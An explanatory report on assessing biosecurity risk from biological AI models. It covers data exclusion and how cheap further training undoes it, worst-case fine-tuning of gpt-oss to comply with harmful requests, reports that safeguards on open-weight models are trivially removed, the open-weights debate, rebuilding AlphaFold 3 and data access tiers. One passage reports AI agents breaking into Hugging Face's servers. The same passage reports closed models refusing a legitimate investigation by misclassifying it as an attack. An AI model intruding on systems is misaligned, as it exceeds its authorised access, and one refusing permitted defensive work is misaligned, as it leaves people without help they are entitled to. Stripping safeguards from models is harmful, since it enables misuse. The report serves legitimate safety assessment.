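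The score for mutations is the correlation between the model's ranking and the laboratory's, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The released Evo 2 model scored 0.034 on average, and 0.164 after further training that took about 29 hours on an H100 chip. That correlation is still weak, but it is much closer to that of ESM-2, whose developers had not excluded these viruses. Wei and colleagues conclude that data exclusion may not be particularly effective on its own.

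The protection was weakest when the model could train on close relatives of the excluded species. When Wei and colleagues held one species back from the further training, the model still improved quickly on that species. When they held back a whole genus (the next larger group), it improved much less or not at all. This suggests that excluding only a short list of species would gain a developer little, because the model can learn about them from their relatives.

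Wei and colleagues had no version of Evo 2 trained on unfiltered data, so they couldn't tell how much ability the exclusion had removed. ESM-2 is an imperfect substitute for one because it was trained on proteins, while Evo 2 was trained on DNA.

Maiwald and colleagues provided the missing comparison in October 2026. Their team included researchers from the University of Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies risks from advanced AI) and SecureBio (a non-profit that works on biological risks). They trained new models with ESM-2's architecture in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. At each size, they trained one model on all the data and others on data without certain viral proteins. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and closely related proteins from other organisms. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans.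 Models of the same size received the same amount of training, so the comparison isolates the effect of removing the proteins.

Removing viral proteins from the training data lowered the largest model's average correlation with measurements by 0.124 across 31 viral protein datasets, and barely changed its scores on 186 non-viral ones. The effect was greater in larger models. From the smallest size to the largest, the average correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for models trained with viral proteins and by only 0.071 for those trained without them. On other proteins, both rose by about 0.23.

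The exclusion was less effective in some cases than the averages suggest. At the three smallest model sizes, it made no statistically significant difference to predictions about mutations. In the largest model, most of the loss in performance came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no loss. An assessor therefore can't assume that data exclusion has had the intended effect, especially in a small model, unless the developer has tested it on the relevant proteins.

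Further training restored the performance lost through data exclusion for about $80 of computing or less, even in the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that exclusion is moderately effective but can be undone by someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. Recovery cost more in larger models, so exclusion might be harder to undo in biological models larger than the ones they trained.

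### Why exclusion seemed to last longer in language models

An earlier study of language models was more encouraging. For *Deep Ignorance* (August 2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They used a list of keywords to flag documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological threats. Their strong filter removed every flagged document, about 8 percent of those in the main phase of training. In a weaker version, a second model checked the documents flagged in the final phase of training and put the harmless ones back.

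They measured the models' knowledge with multiple-choice questions on harmless biology that serves as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models had much less of this knowledge and did as well as the unfiltered model on general tests. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied with a question.

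The results differ from BioRiskEval's partly because the two teams made different comparisons. O'Brien and colleagues found that data exclusion did far better than safeguards added after training, which further training can usually undo within a few hundred steps. Wei and colleagues examined how closely an altered Evo 2 could approach a model trained on unfiltered data, which is a more demanding test.

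The contrast almost disappears when measured in money. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run of further training in *Deep Ignorance* took close to 10 hours on an H200 chip and would cost about $50. That is less chip time than the 29 hours in BioRiskEval, although the models and tests are too different for a precise comparison. The estimate applies only to someone who already has suitable data and knows how to train a language model.

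Casper and colleagues suggest that data exclusion lasts longer when it removes an entire scientific field, as in *Deep Ignorance*, than when it removes a niche topic, as in BioRiskEval. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Maiwald and colleagues removed every viral protein and still found that the effect didn't last.

The nature of biological data may also matter. A language model trained on many texts about plant diseases can't infer from them the result of a particular experiment on an animal virus. But proteins share ancestors and obey the same physics, so a model trained on other organisms may already have learned much of what it needs to make predictions about viruses. Maiwald and colleagues' larger filtered models were somewhat better at viral proteins than their smaller ones, although none had been trained on viral proteins. Wei and colleagues also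 found signs that the released version of Evo 2 already contained some relevant information. Neither result proves this explanation, because no team trained a language model and a biological model under matching conditions.

An assessor can give data exclusion some credit for limiting what people can do with a downloaded model before they modify it. But for a skilled person who has the right data, it adds perhaps tens of dollars and a few days of work, at least for models of the sizes tested so far.

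### What the studies of open-weight language models found

Open-weight language models also matter when assessing a biological model, because they might help people use it. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents based on language models can carry out initial interactions with biological tools, which could reduce the expertise people need to use those tools. A company that hosts such an agent can refuse to help with a suspicious project, but no company is in a position to intervene if the agent runs on open weights.

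OpenAI studied the worst-case risks of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They acted as this adversary and trained gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology.

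The altered model scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of the company's own biology tests. On tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, with web browsing. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, and this contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

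The study was unusually thorough, though OpenAI was judging its own product against its own threshold. It also compared an altered gpt-oss with rival models that nobody had altered in the same way, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. The study's models, both closed and open, are well out of date. According to CBS News, the Chinese company Moonshot AI says its open-weight Kimi K3 consistently beats some leading closed models in certain categories, although it still trails the best of them. An assessor can reuse the study's design, but the finding of a small added risk applies to the models available in August 2025.

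The study also gives weak evidence about data exclusion. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of some biological data. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biological data had not been reduced in this way. Casper and colleagues take this as a sign that the details of a filter matter, but developers often publish too little about their filters for outsiders to compare them.

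In 2026, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, tested several open-weight language models. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, said in an interview that the models' capabilities were comparable to those of leading closed models and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She didn't name the models or give a price in the interview, so her account is best read as qualitative. She added that closed models can be tampered with too, and that it is unclear whether anyone will ever build a fully tamper-resistant one.

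A hosted chatbot's refusals offer less protection if a capable open-weight model will answer the same question. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open ones, and concludes that even strong safeguards on closed models offer little practical security if capable and permissive alternatives are freely available. An assessor therefore shouldn't assume that novices can't misuse a biological model just because the best-known chatbots would refuse to help them run it.

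### The case for open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written a month later, puts the number of signatories above a hundred. The companies acknowledged that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that they make advanced AI more accessible and transparent, and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. They also argued that defenders need models as capable as attackers' models.

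Anthropic didn't sign. Days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, writing that the opposite seemed at least as likely. According to Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic has said that it supports open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Most biological models might well meet that condition, if Halstead is right that they present limited risk.

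The studies of data exclusion support both sides of this disagreement. Wei and colleagues could independently test Evo 2's exclusion for weaknesses because the Arc Institute had published the weights; the web interface alone would not have been enough. But if another developer invents a more durable safeguard, nobody can add it to the copies of Evo 2 that people have already downloaded.

The companies' argument about defence comes mainly from cybersecurity, and an incident in July shows why they find it persuasive. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading closed models, but they blocked the work because they misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead.

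The same problem currently seems less common in biology. SecureBio found that almost every language model it tested answered almost every harmless biology question, and the lowest score was 75 percent. The argument also applies only partly to biology, because a programmer can often fix a software flaw within days, while a vaccine has to be developed, tested and manufactured. Even so, vaccine researchers may need a model that handles viruses well, and a host that screens out viral sequences could hinder their work.

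Open weights also have more everyday benefits. If privacy rules prevent a hospital from sending patients' genomes to an outside company, it can download a model and run it on its own computers to look for mutations that cause disease. A drug company might do the same to keep its unpublished molecules confidential. A downloaded model also stays the same, which makes published results easier to repeat. If a result came from a hosted model, other scientists may be unable to repeat the work after the host updates or closes the service.

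Hosted access could supply some of these benefits, at least in part.

| Benefit | What hosted access could supply | What still needs the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Routine predictions | Nearly everything, often without the user needing special hardware or programming skills | Use without an internet connection, or in numbers the host won't allow |
| Independent safety testing | Tests of the model's outputs, and deeper tests if the host gives researchers special access | Tests of how the model behaves after outsiders alter it, unless the host allows them |
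| Defensive research | Most work, if the host recognises legitimate users | Work that the host's safeguards block by mistake |
| Reproducibility | Repeat runs, as long as the host keeps old versions available | A guarantee that doesn't depend on the host |
| Use on private data | Analysis under contract or on a private connection | Analysis of data that may not leave the organisation |
| Adaptation to a new task | Fine-tuning of the kinds the host supports | Changes to the model's design, or fine-tuning on data the host may not see |

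Several entries in the last column don't require a public download. The hospital, for example, could apply for the weights under managed access, as could a team that wants to test the model's safeguards. Managed access would mainly disadvantage people whom the developer doesn't recognise as legitimate, or who never learn that they can apply. For a low-risk model, that disadvantage could easily outweigh the gain in security.

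Casper and colleagues also suggest using a delayed release as a trial. A university might host a new protein model for six months, watch for unexpected uses, and then decide whether to allow downloads.

### What the tests leave out

All of these studies took place on computers. Wei and colleagues measured how well a model predicted existing laboratory results. Wallace and colleagues asked questions about laboratory protocols, which is closer to practical work. A higher score may therefore mean that a model has become more useful to an attacker, but it doesn't show that an attack has become more likely to succeed.

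Guerra describes getting information from a model as one small step on a long path. An attacker would also have to obtain materials, build and test a biological agent, turn it into a weapon and release it, and might fail or lose interest at any stage. She says the whole path is very hard to test, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of parts of it. In August 2026, she told Axios (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026) that the field had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. But she was more concerned about open-source biological tools and data, including those from universities, than about the proprietary ones that drug companies already restrict.

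The cost estimates don't account for the expertise of the people doing the work. The $80 figure covers the computing for a successful run by a team of specialists, but not the years they spent learning how to do it or the attempts that failed. Zhang writes that developers often leave such assumptions about attackers implicit or inconsistent, and proposes that they state six things before they test a model: the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. The studies discussed here differ widely on at least the money. OpenAI assumed a budget of millions of dollars, while Maiwald and colleagues looked for the smallest budget that would work. Their results don't conflict, but they apply to attackers with different budgets.

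The answers also determine how much restricting the weights would achieve. A lone person with little money may give up if the right tool isn't available, but a state weapons programme could probably train its own. RAND (2026) therefore recommends combining managed access and safeguards for open-source models with other defences, such as screening customers who order biological materials and responding quickly to outbreaks. An assessor who finds a model's data exclusion weak should check which of these other defences would still hinder a user.

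Each study also tested models largely in isolation, whereas a real user might combine a biological model with an agent, public databases and help from colleagues. Lee and colleagues recommend targeted tests of agents' ability to design biological molecules, because their own tests covered only the first steps of using a tool.

Laboratory work may be the largest obstacle that these tests omit, but better equipment, commercial services or more capable AI could make it easier. The assessor therefore has to consider how difficult laboratory work is likely to be for as long as people have copies of the weights.

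## What open data and open code change in the risk

Even if a developer keeps a model's weights private, someone else may be able to train another model that does the same job. How hard that is depends largely on which other parts of the release are public.

### How outsiders can replace closed weights

A team that wants to replace closed weights needs a description of the method, training code, suitable data, computing power and people who can make these work together. The team prepares the data, runs the training code, compares the new model's predictions with the original's, looks for mistakes and usually trains again. The new weights will differ from the originals, but the two models may perform about equally well.

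A detailed paper can sometimes make up for private training code, as it did for the OpenFold team, but private data are harder to replace. If a company measured the stability of 50,000 enzyme variants and published none of the results, outsiders would have to repeat the measurements or find a public dataset that is nearly as good.

Inference code without weights gives a team rebuilding the model a precise specification of the architecture and of how the program turns an input into numbers, so the team doesn't have to work these out from a paper. It usually doesn't show how the developers selected the data, how they measured errors during training or when they changed the settings. Training code covers much of this. A team that also has the training data can run the original procedure instead of reconstructing it, and can change the data to produce a variant.

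| What the public can get | What an outsider can do with it | What they still need for a working model |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code only | Study the architecture and prepare inputs | Weights, or everything required to train them |
| Training code only | Train a model of the same design on other data | Suitable data, computing power and skill |
| Training data only | Study the data, or train a model of a different design | Training code, computing power and skill |
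| Training code and data | Train a close equivalent or a variant | Computing power and some skill |
| A detailed paper and public raw data | Rewrite the code, rebuild the dataset and train | Computing power, and more skill and time |

### Rebuilding AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 is the best-documented case. Google DeepMind described the model in a May 2024 paper with a long technical supplement, but did not publish the training code. The official weights are still available only from Google DeepMind, according to *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026). Several teams have trained their own versions since the 2024 paper.

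A team based mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) first posted its model, Boltz-1, in November 2024, about six months after Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 3. In *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2025) explain that they started from the description in the AlphaFold 3 supplement and wrote their own training and inference code. They trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank with the same cut-off date as AlphaFold 3, September 2021. They also computed new alignments with a public tool and used about 270,000 predicted structures that the OpenFold team had published.

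Wohlwend and colleagues changed some steps of AlphaFold 3's method when they built Boltz-1, including the order of some calculations, the way the program cuts large molecules into smaller pieces, and the formula for weighting errors during training. Training AlphaFold 3 took about four times as much computing time as training Boltz-1. The researchers credit some of the difference to their changes, but they tested those changes on a smaller model and had no budget to isolate the effect of each at full size.

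Boltz-1's developers compared it with AlphaFold 3 on 541 recently published structures and 66 from a structure-prediction contest. AlphaFold 3 was slightly more accurate overall, probably because its developers had used extra training data for RNA and DNA. For proteins binding to other proteins or to small molecules, the differences between the two models were within the margin of error. In an updated version, Boltz-1x, 97 percent of top predictions passed a set of basic checks for physical plausibility, compared with about 58 percent for AlphaFold 3. Boltz-1's developers ran these tests themselves, but they published the inputs, outputs and scoring scripts. The code, weights and data all have the permissive MIT licence, so companies that could not get AlphaFold 3's weights could use Boltz-1 instead.

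The Chinese company ByteDance released another rebuild, Protenix, in January 2025 and a new version, Protenix-v1, in February 2026. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026) reports ByteDance's claim that Protenix-v1 is the first open-source model to outperform AlphaFold 3 on a range of tests with the same data cut-off, model size and computing budget for predictions. A third rebuild, RosettaFold-3, came with its training data, code and weights. *Accelerating Biomolecular Modeling with AtomWorks and RF3* claims only that RosettaFold-3 narrows the gap between AlphaFold 3 and the earlier open versions.

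The OpenFold project had to rebuild the most data. AlphaFold 3's developers had trained it partly on predicted structures, because laboratories have determined the structures of only a small fraction of known proteins. The *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report* describes how the OpenFold3 Team recreated this part of the dataset for 13 million protein sequences. For each sequence, they predicted two structures using AlphaFold 2's public weights and kept the one with the higher confidence score. They then trained their model on 256 H100 chips for 155,000 steps.

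The OpenFold3 team released a first preview in 2025 and a second in March 2026. Between the two releases, the team found several bugs in its own work, including an error in how the model used known structures of similar proteins. The second preview did about as well as AlphaFold 3 on most types of molecule. It was slightly behind on some, such as complexes of two proteins, and level or ahead on others, such as single proteins, but most differences were within statistical variation. AlphaFold 3 was still the best overall at placing small molecules, and the team concluded that no rebuild had fully matched it on every type of molecule.

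The gap was clearest for antibodies, the immune proteins that many modern drugs are based on. The June 2026 review *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 placed 47.9 percent of antibodies acceptably on their targets in the FoldBench benchmark, well ahead of its competitors. *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* also reports that Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, is generally slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 3.

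That lead may already be gone. In July 2026, Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* gave success rates of 67 to 76 percent on the FoldBench antibody test for three newer open models. On a stricter test, where recent structures could not have been in the training data, AlphaFold 3 scored 60.9 percent. Two of the newer models scored higher and the third, Protenix-v2, scored slightly lower. Tamarind Bio sells access to such models and took AlphaFold 3's scores from earlier publications rather than rerunning it, so this is weak evidence until an independent group repeats the comparison.

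The rebuilds depended on earlier open releases. Boltz-1 used OpenFold's predicted structures, and OpenFold3 used AlphaFold 2's weights. An assessor judging how easily outsiders could replace a model should therefore list the public models and datasets those outsiders could use, including those from other developers.

As well as asking whether a malicious person could rebuild the model, the assessor needs to estimate how likely a competent, well-meaning team is to rebuild it and publish the weights. Very few people could have trained an equivalent of AlphaFold 3, but anyone could download Boltz-1 once the MIT team had posted it. Such a release was very likely for AlphaFold 3, because drug companies wanted a version they could use commercially. A specialised model with obvious hazards would probably attract fewer such teams, and some might decide not to publish.

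### What the computing would cost

An assessor can estimate the cost of the computing from the number of operations in a training run. The calculation has two steps:

- chip-hours = operations ÷ (effective operations per second × 3,600)
- cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

The effective speed is the speed a chip reaches during real training, which is well below the maker's stated maximum because the chip spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The example below assumes a maximum of 10^15 operations per second, about right for an NVIDIA H100 at the precision commonly used for training. It also assumes that training uses 40 percent of that maximum, so the effective speed is 4 × 10^14 operations per second and one chip-hour is 1.44 × 10^18 operations.

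The calculation assumes a price of $5 per chip-hour, the rate implied by *Deep Ignorance*, which estimates that 10 hours of further training cost about $50. It also assumes that the data are ready and that a single run succeeds. Epoch AI has estimates of training compute for only a small share of biological models, and these range from 10^17 to 10^24 operations.

| Operations in the training run | Chip-hours | Cost at $5 per chip-hour |
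|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 0.07 (about 4 minutes) | $0.35 |
| 10^20 | 69 | $350 |
| 10^22 | 6,900 | $35,000 |
| 10^23 | 69,000 | $350,000 |
| 10^24 | 694,000 | $3.5 million |

A team with 256 chips could finish the largest run in about 113 days.

Epoch AI puts the same range at a single GPU-day to "the high millions of dollars". Its upper figure is roughly two or three times the estimate in the table. If training used 20 percent of the chip's maximum speed instead of 40, the cost would double to about $7 million, which fits Epoch AI's description. Biological models with unusual architectures may well use chips this inefficiently. The lower figures are much further apart. Taking a full day for 10^17 operations implies an effective speed of only about 10^12 per second, which would be consistent with an old chip or a model too small to use a modern one fully. This gap matters little in practice,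 because neither four minutes nor a day of one chip's time would stop anybody.

The estimate is therefore good enough to distinguish a model that costs hundreds of dollars to train from one that costs millions, but not a $3 million model from a $7 million one. It also needs a date, since chips get faster and prices change.

The sum leaves out several costs that can be larger than the training run. For OpenFold3, SandboxAQ, which contributed to the project, reports 40 million CPU hours for generating data and 5 million GPU hours "beyond model training". The second figure is about seven times the chip-hours in the table's last row. These numbers come from promotional material, and the chips may have been slower than the one assumed here. Even so, the final run may be a small part of the total cost.

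Teams also train models that they never release. Ahdritz and colleagues trained 15 versions of OpenFold for 10,000 steps each to see how much the results varied by chance. Together, these runs took up to twice as many steps as the full training run, which took more than 75,000. The OpenFold3 team had to train again after it found bugs in the first preview. Ahdritz and colleagues considered a complete training run from scratch too expensive, so they used DeepMind's weights to predict the additional structures.

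The sum also excludes salaries. The Boltz-1 paper has 13 authors, and the report on OpenFold3's second preview lists more than 60 contributors from universities, companies and a US national laboratory. Several of those organisations also donated computing time.

A team that starts today would avoid some of this work. In March 2026, the OpenFold Consortium, which runs the project, published the training datasets along with the code and weights. OpenFold says the datasets include the 13 million predicted structures, so a team that downloads them doesn't have to spend those processor hours again. Open data can save more effort in a rebuild than open training code does, at least for a model whose data took this much computing to prepare.

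### Skill, and whether AI agents could supply it

Even with a detailed paper, rebuilding a model takes knowledge that nobody has written down. In Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*, Woody Sherman, who chairs the OpenFold Consortium's executive committee, says that some of the tweaks behind AlphaFold 3 are known only to its creators. He adds that technical settings for parts of the calculation appear in neither the code nor the supplement. His team tried to match them, but some differences remain.

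This kind of knowledge has given developers some protection. A small group that understood biology but had never trained a large model might spend months on mistakes that the OpenFold3 team would spot in a day.

AI agents may weaken that protection. In July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, warned that agents "may increasingly be capable" of approximating some functions of restricted biological tools from published papers, datasets and software. It also expects that non-experts may sometimes use agents to build or adapt tools for narrow tasks.

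This is a projection that draws on the Forum's conversations with experts from its member companies and elsewhere. The evidence the Forum cites on tool use shows agents taking the first steps with existing tools, which is easier than rebuilding an unavailable one. The Forum recommends that AI developers test whether their agents can reproduce closed tools from public information. Until developers publish the results of such tests, an assessor can't quantify the effect.

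The effect would also vary between models. An agent might write training code from a paper or find a bug like the ones in OpenFold3's first preview, but it couldn't supply 256 H100 chips or a company's private measurements. Small models with a clear published method and public data would be the most exposed, and according to Epoch AI, most biological models are small. If a developer withholds such a model's weights and relies on the model being hard to rebuild, the assessor should record that reliance with a date and review it when agents improve.

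### Open data for training and for auditing

Epoch AI thinks that progress in biological AI depends more on data availability and quality than on computing power, and that computing power may matter even less for capabilities related to misuse. If so, the data entry in a release record deserves more attention than it usually gets.

Open data let other people train a new model, which may take millions of sequences, or adapt an existing one, which often takes far fewer. *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* describes a harmless example, AlphaRank. Its developers took part of Protenix, which predicts structures, and fine-tuned it on two public databases of how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. The resulting system ranks potential drugs by binding strength, a task Protenix was not built for.

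The size of a dataset is a poor guide to the risk of publishing it. A vast collection of ordinary protein sequences may add almost nothing to what people can already do, while a few thousand new measurements of one hazardous property might let someone adapt a general model that is already public.

Open data also let outsiders check what a model was trained on. An auditor can search the dataset for sequences that the developer claims to have excluded. The search should include close relatives of the excluded species, since Wei and colleagues found that Evo 2 could learn about an excluded species from its relatives. An auditor can also check whether a model's good test results come from examples that were in its training data. The OpenFold3 Team did this for several models by grouping test cases by their similarity to the training data and reporting accuracy for each group. They also marked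 Boltz-2 as having an advantage because its training data were more recent.

Without the data, an auditor has to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* describes a test of AlphaFold 3 in which researchers altered the part of a protein where a small molecule binds. They concluded from the model's predictions that it was still relying partly on memorised training examples. Such tests can reveal a problem, but they are poor at proving that a developer excluded a particular group of sequences.

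An audit of open data is reliable only if the published dataset is the one the developer used. OpenFold3's public RNA dataset differs slightly from the one the model was trained on, as its developers openly state. After training, they discovered that software on one type of chip had made some of the predicted RNA structures chemically less valid, so they published corrected structures. The difference is harmless, but an auditor should ask any developer whether the files are identical and record the answer beside the link.

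The two uses of open data, training new models and auditing existing ones, can also be separated. A new team needs its own copy of the data, but an auditor could search the data on the developer's computers and take away only the results. This would be needlessly complicated for most biological data, because there is no reason to withhold them from anyone. For a hazardous dataset, it would let auditors check the developer's claims without giving everyone the data to train a model.

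### Biosecurity Data Levels

In February 2026, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposed a system for deciding which datasets to treat in this way. The system sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels by how much they are expected to help a model gain dangerous capabilities. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* reports that a version also appeared in the journal *Science*.

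| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Who would get access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Everyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | Data on the general patterns of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
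| 2 | Data on certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a verified identity | The same, plus security keys and hidden identifiers in the data |
| 3 | Data on certain traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Users with approval for their specific purpose | The same, plus work inside a secure environment |
| 4 | Data on changes that could make viruses with human pandemic potential more dangerous than known forms | Users who pass a screening in advance | The same, plus further identity checks and records of where data came from |

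The name is modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales are unrelated. A laboratory at biosafety level 3 can produce data classed as level 0, so an assessor shouldn't infer one level from the other.

At the upper two levels, researchers would work in a trusted research environment, a secure computing system where approved people can run code on the data but can't remove the data. Someone would check the results before they leave the environment. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid researchers to export the weights of any model trained there on the most hazardous data, because the weights would contain much of what could be learned from the data.

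The proposal covers only newly created data. A government or funder can set conditions before a laboratory shares a new dataset, but nobody can recall every copy of a dataset that has been public for years. Bloomfield and colleagues also point out that computing and coding skill are now widely available, while biological data are still relatively expensive to produce and require expertise. Controls on new data would therefore apply to a resource that is still scarce.

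This choice limits what the levels could achieve, because many genomes that would fall under level 1 are already public. The proposal would therefore do little to prevent the kind of further training that weakened Evo 2's data exclusion. It might matter more for future laboratory measurements of how changes in a virus affect its behaviour, which Bloomfield and colleagues consider especially useful for dangerous capabilities. They argue that developers would have less reason to worry about publishing the weights of general models if people could not get those data.

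Under the proposal, an independent board of experts would turn the levels into precise rules, so that researchers could classify a project before starting it without guessing. The rules would apply to companies as well as government-funded scientists. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed date and could appeal it. These conditions respond to complaints about current US rules for human genetic data, under which committees can take months to consider a request and appeals are difficult or impossible.

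The proposal would end restrictions on data about a pathogen causing a major outbreak, since health authorities and vaccine developers need such data quickly. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* calls this a genuine tension, because the pressure to share widely is greatest when the data concern an active threat. The proposal would also need other countries to adopt similar rules, because otherwise researchers could publish the same kind of data elsewhere.

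### Whether anyone can identify risky data in advance

In 2025 the National Academies, which advise the United States government on science, had been much more sceptical of data restrictions. They argued that it is difficult to trace a neural network's prediction back to particular features of its training data. If nobody can do this reliably, nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent a harmful prediction, such as how to make a virus more dangerous, while keeping a related beneficial one, such as whether a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main alternative is to exclude large amounts of data, which the Academies think would be impractical and more likely to hinder research, because the most capable models depend on all the available data.

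They recommend almost the opposite policy for biological data in general. They say research agencies should treat their databases as strategic assets, fund high-quality public datasets that suit AI, and keep good records of where the data came from.

Parts of the data-level proposal answer this argument. Bloomfield and colleagues sort data by broad type rather than trying to find individual dangerous data points, and they leave the vast majority of data unrestricted. They also propose controlled access rather than exclusion, so approved researchers could still train models on sensitive data for beneficial purposes. As evidence that broad types matter, they cite ESM3 and Evo 2, which performed worse on viral tasks after their developers left out viral data.

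Bloomfield and colleagues concede that their levels rest on uncertain assumptions. The levels assume that a model's abilities closely follow the kind of data it was trained on, and that measurements of how viruses behave are more dangerous than sequences alone. But some models already predict useful properties of viruses from sequences without such measurements. If models become good enough at this, Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the levels would need revision. They describe the present version as a set of hypotheses and ask for experiments that include and exclude particular types of data.

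The experiments by Maiwald and colleagues are of this kind, although Maiwald also co-wrote the proposal. They suggest that developers can target a broad category without damaging the model overall. But the Academies' example concerned harmful and beneficial predictions about viruses, which these experiments didn't separate. The Academies' argument still holds on that narrower point, and it is a good reason to prefer controlled access over deletion.

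The two sides also disagree about what the same precedent shows. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* notes that the version in *Science* cites All of Us, a large US health research programme, as a sign that tiered access to data is feasible. Researchers there analyse participants' records on a secure platform. The National Academies point out that researchers can't take a model trained on the platform out of it, and that this may make the programme a poor template for data used to train AI. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that existing secure environments have not hosted very large training runs, and want Congress to fund one that could.

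No one has yet shown that the five levels are in the right order, so an assessor shouldn't treat a level as a measurement of risk. The distinction behind them is still useful when a developer plans to publish a model and its data together. Publishing a selection of data from public archives mostly saves other people time. But if the developer has newly measured how a pathogen behaves, the dataset could be the most consequential part of the release, and the decision to publish it should be separate from the decision about the code and weights.

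## Combining openness and capability in one assessment

Publishing a model's weights or data matters for biosecurity only if the model can do something that would help an attacker. An assessor therefore needs to consider the release record together with an estimate of the model's capability. Combining the two into a single score is convenient for ranking hundreds of tools, but a developer deciding what to publish for one model will learn more by comparing the possible releases directly.

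### How the Global Risk Index rates a tool

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, took the single-score approach in their Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published in 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, describes the method in six steps. The researchers defined eight categories of tool, including protein engineering, vaccine design and the automation of experiments. They found 1,131 tools in these categories and narrowed the list to 57 at the frontier. Chan and colleagues put the initial count at 1,107, but the difference doesn't affect the ratings, which cover only the 57.

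The 57 finalist tools came from 24 countries, and developers had released most of them in the 18 months before the research.

Next, the researchers rated each finalist on its "misuse-relevant capability", meaning what it could contribute to harm, and its "maturity and availability", meaning how well developed it is and how easily others can get it. Finally, they combined these ratings into a composite score and used it to sort the tools into three groups. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the Red and Amber groups, which leaves 29 in the third.

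| Group | Tools | Share of the 57 | What the index recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Considering action, with a follow-up assessment case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

The index is meant to help choose tools for deeper assessment, such as interactive or computational testing. A Red rating is therefore a reason to examine a tool more closely and doesn't imply that anyone has misused it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no known case of someone using a biological AI tool to cause real-world harm.

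A score that combines openness and capability can change even if the tool does not. Suppose a company has a very capable tool that only its own staff can use. Low availability would presumably hold its score down. If the company posted the weights online, the score would rise, although the tool could do nothing new. Someone who saw only the combined score would not know whether the tool had improved or the company had released it, so an assessor should always report the separate openness and capability ratings alongside it.

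Chan and colleagues consider accessibility as well as capability and the potential consequences of the biological function involved when they assign tools to risk tiers. Their tiers depend on context, so the same capability can be in different tiers in different settings. In Carter and Butchello's managed-access framework, the developer instead assigns a risk level based on what the tool can do, then chooses the access that suits it.

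Both approaches are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. A government deciding which existing tools need attention has good reason to count availability, because a tool that anyone can download is more urgent than one its developer keeps private. A developer choosing how to release a model should leave availability out of the initial rating. Otherwise, a plan to keep the model private would lower its score, and the low score might then seem to justify publishing it.

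### What 13 Red tools can support

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 61.5 percent of the tools with high misuse potential were "fully open source". There were 13 such tools, so eight of them must have been fully open source.

Neither the Safety Report nor Zakaria's slides define "fully open source", and the slides state only that over 60 percent of these tools are "open source". The phrase could mean that a developer published the code, weights and training data, or only that people can download and modify the code. An assessor who quotes the figure should include the definition from the index's methods report and should not assume the eight tools meet the Open Source Initiative's standard.

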